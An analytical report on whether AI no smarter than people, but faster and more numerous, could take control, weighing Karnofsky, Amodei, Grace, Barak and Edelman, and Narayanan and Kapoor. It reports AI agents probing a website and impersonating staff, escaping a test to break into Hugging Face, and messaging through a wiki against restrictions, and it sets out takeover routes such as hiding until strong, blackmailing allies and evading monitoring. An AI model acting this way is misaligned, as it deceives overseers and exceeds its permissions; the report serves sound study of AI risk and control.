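# Whether human-like AI, only faster and more numerous, poses a new kind of risk

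## The question and the terms it needs

Human-level AI can do nearly any intellectual task that a capable person could do working remotely at a computer. Much of the writing on the dangers of AI concerns machines well beyond that level, with an understanding no human has. A narrower dispute concerns AI that reasons roughly as able people do but runs faster and in greater numbers than any employer could hire. Some writers hold that speed and numbers alone could let such AI take control of the world from people. Others answer that people have outwitted, conquered and displaced one another throughout history without ending humanity, and that such AI would be one more strong competitor.

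A hypothetical firm can run a million copies of a capable remote worker, each thinking ten times faster than a person. The worker has no body, but it can write software, read contracts, trade shares, negotiate by email, and design a part and order it from a factory. No copy is cleverer than a good human professional. But an employee works about 40 hours a week, while a copy can work all 168 at ten times the pace. Each copy can therefore do as much thinking as 42 employees, and the million copies together can do as much as 42 million.

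Speed also has an effect that numbers alone cannot match. One copy could do a 2,000-hour working year of pure thinking in 200 hours, a little over eight days. A rival who hired 42 million people would match the firm's total output but still wait the whole year for any result in which each step depends on the one before. Serial speed is how fast one copy completes such a chain of steps. A bottleneck is a step that faster thinking cannot shorten, such as an experiment, a delivery or another person's consent. If the factory needs three weeks to make the part, the fast worker still waits three weeks, which feels like thirty weeks at that pace.

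Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It has 50 million geniuses, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, working at ten to a hundred times human speed, though the response time of the physical world might hold them back. The firm's workers are merely good at their jobs, so an argument that works for Amodei's country may not work for the firm.

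### How near human-level AI is

Holden Karnofsky's blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) uses the standard of a remote worker, a system without a human body that can do anything a person working from a computer could do. On a strict reading, no AI met that standard in late 2026, though the best models had come close enough for people to argue about it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business-school professor Ethan Mollick used a slightly looser test, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He judged that Anthropic's newest model "almost" passed. He wrote that it was often expert but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He also noted that his test leaves out a lot, since computer work is only one task among many in most jobs.

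Trials on real work suggest the same. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models the tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as it would mark an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models scored 65 per cent on average. Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the group's standard for an employee. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses a stricter measure, which gives no credit for partly finished work. It counts the share of freelance projects, from architecture to video, on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The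 best agent managed 2.5 per cent when the test first appeared and 15.8 per cent by mid-2026. The firm with its million good workers is therefore still hypothetical, but the trend is making it less far-fetched.

### Copies, and the computation that runs them

A copy is one running instance of an AI model. The model is a large file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run many copies at once, each doing different work.

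Training compute is the computation used to make a model, and inference compute is the computation used to run it. Making a model takes far more computation than running one copy. Cold Takes compares this to Windows, which Microsoft spent a great deal to develop but a customer spends very little to run. So when training ends, the developer owns enough chips to run many copies at once. Amodei estimates millions of copies; Karnofsky, using different assumptions, estimated several hundred million.

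The capacity to run AI agents is already growing, ahead of human-level AI. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps on its own. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents the world's chips could run, based on projected shipments of the high-speed memory that limits chip production. The hardware produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models of 2026, or billions on cheaper ones, though slow construction of data centres could delay its use. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) adds that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. These figures measure the number of agents, not their ability. They do suggest that a million is a modest number for the firm, and that if the remote worker arrives, the chips to run it in bulk will probably already exist.

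### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general fields. Bostrom then distinguishes three ways an intellect could reach that level.

Speed superintelligence is a mind that does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain that is detailed enough to think as the brain does. In a passage reprinted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom imagined an emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual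 work in one working day. The outside world would seem almost motionless to such a mind. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could watch it fall for hours.

The teacup example also helps gauge the speed of the firm's workers. A cup takes a little under half a second to fall one metre. At ten thousand times human speed, the fall would seem to last about an hour and a quarter, less than Bostrom's "several hours". At ten times human speed, it would seem to last four and a half seconds, long enough to notice the cup. By "much faster" Bostrom meant several orders of magnitude, that is, several successive multiplications by ten. The firm's workers are only one order of magnitude faster than humans, so they are not speed superintelligences in his sense.

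Collective superintelligence is a large system of ordinary minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. Bostrom illustrates this with MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in every ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at the same time, and it produces new ideas very quickly. Increasing the real Earth's population by half would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold. The firm does as much thinking as 42 million workers, roughly one per cent of the world's workforce, so by head count it falls short here too.

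Quality superintelligence means a mind that is better in kind than a human mind, not just a faster mind or a larger number of minds. There is no known example, so Bostrom uses an analogy with animals. Such a mind would surpass human intelligence by at least as much as human intelligence surpasses that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. A chimpanzee could not write a contract even with more time or the help of other chimpanzees.

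*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, uses baking to illustrate the distinction. A baker can improve by making a cake faster, making more cakes, or making better ones. The guide also shows why speed and numbers are not interchangeable. A person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. A group has to divide the task and communicate, and it cannot produce any single piece of work as fast as one very fast worker can. It may have the advantage of variety, because its members know different things and try different approaches. The guide questions whether even this advantage is specific to groups, since one fast mind could try various approaches in turn.

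The dispute over human-like AI is about what speed and collective superintelligence could do, starting with cases as mild as a firm. It sets aside the third form, quality superintelligence, but only as a starting assumption. Bostrom thought any of the three forms could eventually build the others, and people also disagree about whether enough speed becomes quality.

### Could it, would it, and on whose behalf

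Discussions of AI risk often treat three questions as one: whether such AI could overpower people, whether it would try, and whether people would use it to overpower one another.

Amodei's essay separates them better than most. He asks what a national security adviser should fear from the country of geniuses, and lists five risks: the country might itself be hostile; terrorists and others bent on destruction might use it; a dictator or a rogue company might use it to seize power; it might disrupt the economy while behaving peacefully; and the very rapid change it brings might have indirect effects. On hostility, Amodei thinks the country would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. He treats how likely it is to choose this as a separate question, and rejects both the view that trained machines could never do such a thing and the view that they inevitably will.

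An AI that chose to try to overthrow humanity would be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers and users did not intend and would reject. Misalignment is already a practical concern. Epoch AI reported that in October 2026, AI agents probed its website and impersonated its staff while an outside company was running an alignment evaluation, though they reached no private data. But this incident shows very little about whether a million agents could defeat a government. Karnofsky addresses that question in Cold Takes by assuming the motive. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then asks how the attempt would go.

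The same assumption holds from here on. The question is what human-like AI could do if it tried. For the sake of argument, this report assumes that it would try, but does not claim that this is likely.

The question of people using AI against one another is harder to separate from this one. A million copies that obey a dictator have the same skills as a million that rebel, so evidence about their power bears on both cases. But the dictator also has territory, money, soldiers and a legal claim to be obeyed, which copies acting for themselves would have to get from somebody. A human conqueror's success with AI therefore would not prove that AI could have succeeded alone.

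A worker that is neither a loyal copy nor a rebel can still cause a more ordinary trouble, which economists call an agency problem. Someone who relies on an agent suffers a loss because they cannot fully see what the agent knows and does. Owners have this problem with managers, and clients have it with lawyers. The firm would have it with a million workers who think ten times faster than anyone checking on them.

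### What would make the risk distinctive

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) raises the sceptic's question of why an AI would plot world domination when the many power-hungry people in the world usually go into finance, lobbying or technology instead. The essay considers two answers. A machine might think of a winning strategy that no human has thought of, which the essay doubts. Or it might copy itself across the internet, and the essay allows that an intelligence no better than human might take over the world in that way. Only the second answer still applies if we exclude quality superintelligence.

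A risk from human-like AI is distinctive if its size, speed or permanence has no precedent in human rivalry. Size concerns how many people lose. Conquerors have destroyed whole peoples and states, but they have never subdued everyone at once. Speed concerns whether the losers have time to notice, find allies and respond. Permanence concerns whether they can recover, as subjects of human rulers sometimes have when the ruler died or his servants turned on him. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI rule could be more permanent because a computer in charge, unlike a king, could reprogram its servants to want to obey.

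The bar is high. Cold Takes points out that civilisation came through two world wars without seeming very close to collapse, so an AI that caused a great deal of ordinary trouble would not clear the bar. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) defends what he calls the "normal technology" view of AI's effects, which he says holds until some discontinuity arrives, such as AI that improves itself. Someone who thinks the firm poses a distinctive risk has to say what would cause a discontinuity even without a new kind of mind.

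This report also distinguishes three kinds of bad outcome. A catastrophe is an event that kills or ruins a large part of humanity, whoever causes it. A takeover is AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against people's will, by force or otherwise. Disempowerment is people losing effective influence over their future, suddenly or gradually. Terrorists who used an obedient AI to start a plague could cause a catastrophe without a takeover. A takeover might kill few people. People might also hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they had no influence left, even though no one had seized control. Karnofsky's "defeat" is narrower and more violent than these three, since he means that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

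Four positions divide the field:

- Speed and numbers are enough, because AI no cleverer than able people could come to outnumber and out-resource humanity and then defeat it.
- Clever machines would not gain control, because power rests on much besides intelligence and people could keep hold of it.
- People would lose through ordinary competition, as those who relied on faster and cheaper AI outdid those who did not, with no attack needed.
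- Speed and numbers, in sufficient amounts, add up to a new kind of mind, so that AI which stays human-like while becoming vastly faster and more numerous is not a stable thing to imagine.

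## The case that speed and numbers are enough

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AIs with only the skills of a capable remote worker could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. The usual argument for this danger relies on abilities no person has. Bostrom, for example, imagined a machine that out-plans every human opponent, manipulates people at will and invents weapons that no army can resist. Karnofsky does not dispute that argument, but he thinks the danger would remain without such abilities.

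Karnofsky argues that whoever trains the first human-level AI will own enough computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies would earn money as engineers, scientists and traders, which would buy more chips, and they would find ways to run each copy on less computing power. Their number could quickly reach billions, with an economy at least as large as the human one. Karnofsky compares copies that want to disempower humanity and can coordinate to a huge and fast-growing group of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks anyone who would worry about those people should worry about the copies.

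This argument depends largely on growth. Karnofsky concludes that humanity would be in trouble against a hostile population "in the same ballpark" as its own. Copies equal to five to ten per cent of the workforce would be too few, so they would have to multiply first, which takes time, chips and paying customers.

### Working the count

The starting number comes from one division:

copies running for a year = training compute ÷ compute one copy uses in a year

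Karnofsky adapted his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which uses the human brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need. He assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer) and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The training compute could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6 per cent of the working-age population of about five billion.

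The result depends heavily on the inputs. Cotra's central estimate for running a copy was ten times higher, and changing only that figure reduces the count to 30 million. Karnofsky notes that using all her central assumptions would give a larger population than his, but at a later date.

The number of copies also understates how much work they could do, because, like the firm's workers, they work around the clock. Even at human speed, 300 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time employees, or a quarter of the world's working-age population.

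The owner could also run fewer copies at higher speed. Hardware that runs 300 million copies at human speed could run fewer than 30 million at ten times that speed, and fewer than three million at a hundred times, because running fewer copies at once makes each one faster but lowers the total output. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test of how many coding agents a system can serve at once when each must produce at least 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second (a token is a chunk of text, about three-quarters of a word).

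Memory limits how much faster each copy of a model can run when fewer copies share the chips. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, and many copies can share one reading. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a simplified model of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. By its formulas, cutting the number of copies on the rack from 870 to 100 makes each copy only about 1.4 times faster, while total output falls to a sixth. Any further gain in speed requires faster memory or a smaller model.

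Fast output also doesn't always mean fast work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or eight tokens a second, so an agent producing 60 tokens a second generates them about seven times as fast as a person thinks. But Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* reports that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in late 2025, typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. If it wrote them one after another at 60 a second, the task would take between half an hour and four and a half hours. Engineers would still have to achieve the tenfold speed of the hypothetical firm's workers.

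### Does training cost that much more than running?

Karnofsky's count is large because he assumes that training a model takes far more computation than running it. For language models, this gap may not keep widening, because training on one token takes about three times as much computation as producing one, whatever the size of the model. The computation used to train a model is therefore enough to produce about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, so the size of the population depends on the amount of training data.

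Karnofsky's 300 million copies, thinking at human speed for a year, would produce about 80 quadrillion tokens. The computing power used to train the model would be enough to run that many copies only if the model had been trained on nearly 30 quadrillion tokens. If developers run short of text and spend their extra computation on bigger models, each copy becomes smarter but takes more computation to run, and the number of copies levels off. Developers could avoid this by reusing data many times or by having models generate new data through practice, as in reinforcement learning. The objection therefore makes the size of the population uncertain, but doesn't show that it must be small.

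Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure, but training runs have grown about fivefold a year and at that pace would reach his figure in under five years. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so Grok 4's training compute would be enough to generate between 0.8 and 5 quadrillion tokens.

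The number of tokens in a day's work is harder to estimate. Epoch AI gets 240,000 tokens for an eight-hour day based on the speed of human thought, and 800,000 to eight million based on what GPT-5 used on the software tasks. The computation from the largest known training run could therefore do the work of between 400,000 and 80 million people over a year of 250 working days. Even the top of that range is a sixteenth of the 1.3 billion that Karnofsky's inputs imply.

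A developer, however, owns more chips than one training run needs. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the chips OpenAI used for running models could do the work of about seven million people, on the tasks AI could do at all, with a 90 per cent interval of 400,000 to 300 million. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If OpenAI's capacity grew at the same rate as agent capacity, it would have reached the equivalent of about 32 million people by late 2026.

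The table gives these estimates in full-time human workers, alongside two estimates for the whole world. The row for Nvidia's Blackwell chips combines Epoch AI's estimate of their output on long requests, the kind agents make, with the token counts from the software tasks.

| Hardware | Full-time workers it could match |
|---|---|
| Training compute for the first human-level AI, with the inputs in Cold Takes | about 1.3 billion |
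| Training compute of Grok 4 | 400,000 to 80 million |
| OpenAI's chips for running models, late 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 7 million |
| All Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 | 5 million to 650 million |
| AI chips produced from 2025 to 2027, running top models (Li and Bye) | 140 million to 700 million |

The last row counts only hours, and none of the 2025 and 2026 models can do everything a remote worker does. A true human-level AI might need much more computation per hour of work, or much less. Still, probably no single developer in 2026 could run anything close to Karnofsky's population, though the combined capacity of the world's chips is approaching that level. Those chips are also already in use. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. Most copies would already be working for customers, as Karnofsky also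 expects, so a hostile population would have to pursue its own ends while appearing to do that work.

### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei's country of geniuses is the best-known version of the argument. Like Karnofsky's copies, the geniuses have no bodies and run on the computing power used to train them. At ten times human speed, 50 million geniuses do as much thinking as 500 million people who never sleep, a larger number than Karnofsky's starting population.

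The difference is that each of Amodei's geniuses outdoes Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, which no human does. When he gives the country a fairly good shot at taking over the world, he is judging a population that is more capable than people as well as faster and more numerous. His comparison with Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union is closer to the case where only speed and numbers differ. The people of those countries had ordinary human minds, and other countries had good reason to fear that they would dominate the world, but they also had armies and territory from the start.

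### Bodies, plugs and warning signs

Software could hurt people even though it has no hands. Karnofsky argues that copies could hire or deceive people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and pay for what they need with money from trading and research. Amodei adds that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. None of this requires more than human intelligence. Criminals and intelligence services recruit strangers online, and companies order goods from factories that none of their staff have visited. These arguments do not establish that copies could act in the physical world on the scale of an army.

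The most common reply is that people could switch the machines off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for hostile AI. If people realised early what was happening, they could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers stood. The copies would therefore behave well while their numbers grew, and look for what he calls a headquarters, a property where they could run servers safely.

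He describes several ways the AI copies could get a headquarters. They could win over human allies with money, lies, blackmail or a promise of good treatment after the takeover, and the allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names. They could exploit security holes in their own company's systems, so that its managers saw millions of diligent workers while the copies used the machines for other purposes. Or they could make a deal with a government. From a headquarters they could make money, develop weapons and infiltrate other computers, until attacking them was as unappealing as attacking a small but well-armed country. People elsewhere could still shut down any AI they caught helping, but they would then lose the use of their own servers and robots.

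Some recent evidence supports parts of this story. Karnofsky assumed that security holes are common and that competent people can find many of them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Switching the AIs off would also be expensive. Li and Bye calculate that the leading developers' revenues will reach roughly a trillion dollars a year by the end of 2027 if they keep growing fivefold a year. A government that suspected a plot but had no proof would hesitate to shut down that much business.

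Other evidence favours the view that people could switch such AIs off, because two governments could reach most of the hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China.

Karnofsky's claim that a modest amount of property could house a huge population is also doubtful. By the figures used in the table's Blackwell row, the work of a million people would take between 75 and 9,000 racks. Nvidia had sold about 48,000 such racks by the end of 2025. An order for 75 could pass as an ordinary customer's, but 9,000 would be nearly a fifth of that total and would raise questions about who was paying. Whether large numbers of copies could hide depends on how efficiently human-level AI runs, and nobody knows that yet.

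The third reply is that people would see trouble coming. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. He expects scattered incidents of AI misbehaviour that do not make the world give up AI. The agents that probed Epoch AI's website in October 2026 are an example, since companies went on using agents afterwards. He also points out that before a civil war or revolution, most rebels avoid isolated and hopeless attacks, then join in quickly once they see a chance of winning. But a revolution can spread quickly partly because people can talk to one another without the government listening. An AI company can record everything the copies of its AI write, so the comparison holds only if nobody reads the records carefully or the copies find a way around them.

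### How much the numbers matter

Karnofsky's scenario has hundreds of millions of new AI workers appearing within about a year, around 2036, in a world otherwise much like that of 2022. It leaves out the resources they would need and the competition for those resources. Governments that saw human-level AI coming would compete for chips, as the United States and China already do, and for energy and raw materials. The leading country might use its copies for weapons and surveillance before commercial research, and its rivals might sabotage the project before it was finished.

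The workers would also be hard to use. A trading firm that received a million new employees tomorrow would have no jobs, managers or procedures for them. If AI workers designed a new drug or machine, someone would still have to build prototypes, run trials, win regulators' approval and find buyers. Software and some research are easier to divide among many workers, and managers could prepare in advance or put copies in charge of other copies. Still, the copies would probably earn money, buy chips and multiply more slowly than you would expect from their number alone.

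Rivalry between governments does not make the scenario safer overall. A government that feared sabotage might build its AI laboratory as a fortress, with its own power supply and a small, secretive staff. That would give the AIs a ready-made base that people outside could not easily shut down.

The conclusion may not depend on large numbers. Karnofsky also considers a world that deliberately runs very few copies and leaves most of its chips for other uses. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single AI could break into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few people and earn enough to rent more servers, and from outside this might look like an ordinary trading firm. If that could work, the AIs would not need to start with the first developer's several hundred million copies, and it hardly matters that the estimates for 2026 are lower.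 If banks, cloud companies and police would notice and stop it, a larger population would face the same obstacle until it was strong enough to fight openly. Numbers would decide an open fight, but the copies would first have to gather chips, money and allies without people stopping them.

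## The case that clever machines would not gain control

Sceptics think hostile AI copies would struggle to gather chips, money and allies, however clever they were. Their usual slogan, "Intelligence isn't power", is also the title of a 2026 interview with Narayanan on *The Ezra Klein Show*. The slogan covers at least three arguments that people tend to merge, though any one of them could fail without the others. The first is about where human power comes from, the second is about how far ahead anyone can usefully plan, and the third is about who decides what an AI may access.

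### Knowledge, tools and standing

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from overseas, as well as furniture and electronics. Bob's advantages came from intelligence, but mostly that of other people, who shared and accumulated their discoveries over centuries. Bob also has banks and the internet to help him cooperate with strangers, while Alice has only occasional meetings of tribes. Grace concludes that human-level intelligence on its own is worth almost nothing, "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes."

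If Grace is right, a machine cleverer than any person would still be less capable than a society. Being twice as clever as everyone else would get it a larger share of the technology that anyone can buy, but not better technology. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took a hundred thousand people several years, even though they had the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his quickness. By her reasoning, expecting one slightly superhuman machine to design better weapons than such a project overestimates the machine by a factor of about a hundred thousand. Grace allows an exception for work that depends on the few ablest people. For example, an AI slightly better than the best mathematician could solve a problem that nobody else can.

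Bob gets more than knowledge from society. His power also depends on whether anyone employs him, pays him, listens to him or lets him vote, and people could refuse all of this to an AI. They could also keep an AI from using some knowledge. A factory contains the knowledge of the engineers who designed it, often in a form that its owner could not explain, so an AI can use that knowledge only if someone lets it use the factory. Grace expects AI systems to sell their work, as people do, but the money would go to the systems' owners.

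The obvious reply is that a million copies are very different from Alice. They start with most of what humanity has written down, and they can specialise, divide up a project and check one another's work. Assuming it lasted three years, the Manhattan Project used about 300,000 years of labour. The hypothetical firm does the thinking of 42 million people, so it could put in the same number of hours in under three days. It still could not produce a bomb in that time, because much of the original labour went into building and running plants. But the factor of a hundred thousand came from comparing one mind with many, so it does not apply to a million copies.

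Grace anticipates much of this reply. Her best guess is that AI would draw on humanity's stock of information more easily than people do, and would coordinate better, so it might compete more strongly than a comparison of single minds suggests. She also thinks the outcome probably depends on the total amount of AI thinking. AI systems that together slightly surpassed von Neumann could not take over the world, but systems equal to a million modern civilisations probably could, and the firm falls somewhere in the huge gap between them.

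Corporations, which Grace uses as a comparison elsewhere in the essay, are a better match for the firm. A corporation can do far more than any individual and pursues aims that differ from the public's, yet people keep corporations more or less under control. She notes that this may be because corporations are made of people, who can rein them in. An employee can refuse an order or call a journalist. A firm staffed by copies would lose that protection unless some copies behaved the same way.

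The premise about individual intellect therefore does little to show that large numbers of copies would not gain control. The argument has to rest on standing, which means people must go on denying AI systems the positions from which people exercise power. Karnofsky's copies get around the legal barrier by recruiting humans to sign for land and servers. No AI gained the right to own property or to vote in 2026. But companies already let agents run programs and work through long tasks without a person watching each step, which gives an AI some of what Bob gets from a job, apart from the pay.

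### Planning in an unpredictable world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science, which was a bolder prediction when they wrote in 2022. They doubt that it will surpass people at strategy.

They distinguish short-term from long-term goals. A short-term goal leads to something that others can judge once it is finished, such as a program, a design for a bridge or a choice of shares to hold for a week. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over a decade or taking over the world, needs a strategy that runs for years and involves many people, and nobody can judge it with confidence until someone has carried it out. An AI with only short-term goals can still act in the world, for instance by driving a car or trading shares.

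Barak and Edelman argue that AI could take control only if two conditions held. The first, which they accept for the sake of argument, is that there is a powerful AI with long-term goals. The second, which they doubt, is that in several important fields only AIs with long-term goals are powerful. People facing a machine that was trying to take control could use AIs with short-term goals to help them, and if those AIs were nearly as capable as the machine, it would have no decisive advantage.

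Barak and Edelman's main reason for thinking that clever machines would not gain control is that the world is too unpredictable for very elaborate plans to work well. The error in a forecast grows as the forecast reaches further ahead, until the forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb, and past that point extra intelligence doesn't help. If a small error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, halving the error in the first measurements makes the forecast useful for two more days, and making that error a thousand times smaller adds only about twenty. They expect something similar wherever many people interact. A chess program can work out moves and countermoves because the rules limit what its opponent can do, but a business rival can do something the planner never considered.

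Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one run by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. Both get excellent engineering. The human executive's AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and people could check whether the share rose. The AI chief executive would be more useful than this adviser only if its strategies could not be checked along the way, like a queen sacrifice that makes sense only after a player has examined every reply. Barak and Edelman doubt that directors would follow it blindly for years, and they see little evidence that such strategies work outside games. They add that firms do not choose leaders for raw intellect now, citing Swedish army tests in which the heads of large companies scored below doctors.

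In The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, Adam Elkus borrows the military theorist Clausewitz's word "friction" for the obstacles a plan meets in practice, and thinks other people are the greatest source of it. Vladimir Putin, for example, planned the invasion of Ukraine with a handful of loyal advisers and relied on spies and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. An AI without a body would depend on people even more. Elkus grants that this does not decisively refute the takeover stories. He also notes that public health authorities failed to persuade Americans to wear masks in the Covid-19 pandemic, but a government that needed public cooperation to shut down AI systems might fare no better.

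A reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay points out that an AI has to find only one long strategy that works, while the sceptic has to rule out every one. A more damaging reply is that a takeover may not need a brilliant plan. If nobody can predict events beyond a certain point, good strategy cannot save people either, and the outcome depends on money, numbers, engineering and how fast each side reacts. Barak and Edelman concede that AI will be very good at most of these. Karnofsky's AI copies would not have to foresee the tenth year of their campaign. They could make money this month and revise the plan whenever it failed, more often than slower-thinking humans could.

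The argument therefore needs a further premise, that people will have short-term AI which is nearly as capable as the hostile kind and which stays on their side. Barak and Edelman base this premise on how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries sequences of actions and learns from a reward. If the reward comes only at the end of a long sequence, most attempts hit a dead end before reaching it and teach the system very little. With a 1 per cent chance of a dead end at each step, 37 per cent of attempts get through a hundred steps, but only about four in 100,000 get through a thousand. Developers will therefore reward short pieces of work, and Barak and Edelman see no reason why a system trained like this should acquire aims that span years. They imagine an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, accept a low score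 now and collect high scores later. But its training rewarded each task separately, so it would not have favoured accepting a low score on one task to gain on later ones.

Events in 2026 gave this argument some support by roughly matching the pattern Barak and Edelman predicted. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

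Short-term goals offer less protection than they seem to, however. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers considered this the first real case of an AI escaping control. Others thought the word "rogue" misleading. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who said the agent had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. If he is right, pursuing a good test score was enough to lead the agent to break into a real company. Barak and Edelman could fairly answer that this is far from conquering the world, but people who rely on AI with short-term goals for protection would still have to control it.

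### Keeping capability from becoming power

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor set out their "normal technology" view in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and distinguish it from capability, which is what a system can do. They divide the feared loss of control into two steps, in which rising capability first gives AI systems more power and powerful systems then escape control. People who fear superintelligence usually see little hope of preventing the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, which means trying to ensure that a powerful system will not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep rising indefinitely, and want to stop it from giving AI systems more power.

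Many of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor propose come from ordinary computer security and engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, each worker or program gets only the access its task requires. In the hypothetical firm, a copy that negotiated contracts could not make payments. Circuit breakers would halt a system that crossed a set limit, and simpler, more reliable AIs could watch the more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because either the person would start approving actions without checking them or the firm would lose to a less careful rival. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that many limits on an AI's power, such as not having the password to a bank account, lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

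An AI that hasn't been given the password might be able to steal it, though. If it is good at hacking, it can use that skill to gain access, and so power, without anyone's permission. Least privilege works against such an AI only if the security enforcing it is good enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI systems to earn access gradually. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody trusted it with important decisions. This would catch a crude machine but not Karnofsky's copies, which behave well until they have enough access to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AIs to look for deceit, and a system that fooled them would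 still face safeguards elsewhere. This answer is reasonable if developers actually take these precautions.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that in 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find out how a test was grading them. Other OpenAI agents exchanged messages through an old wiki, despite restrictions on doing so. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

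They also concede that they paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing AI. The 2025 guide held that risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives institutions many chances to step in as it moves from the laboratory into use. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under test. A developer that had just trained a human-level AI could run the million copies on its own machines before any customer, bank or regulator had decided how much to trust them.

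Kapoor and Narayanan think the rest of their view has held up. The agents misbehaved while they were still far from able to do serious harm, they were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. This fits their expectation that danger will grow gradually enough for people to respond. Booth's report partly supports them, since the immediate damage was limited and Hugging Face noticed the attack and went to the police. However, it did so before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Known incidents are also an unreliable guide, because they would not include agents that hid their actions well.

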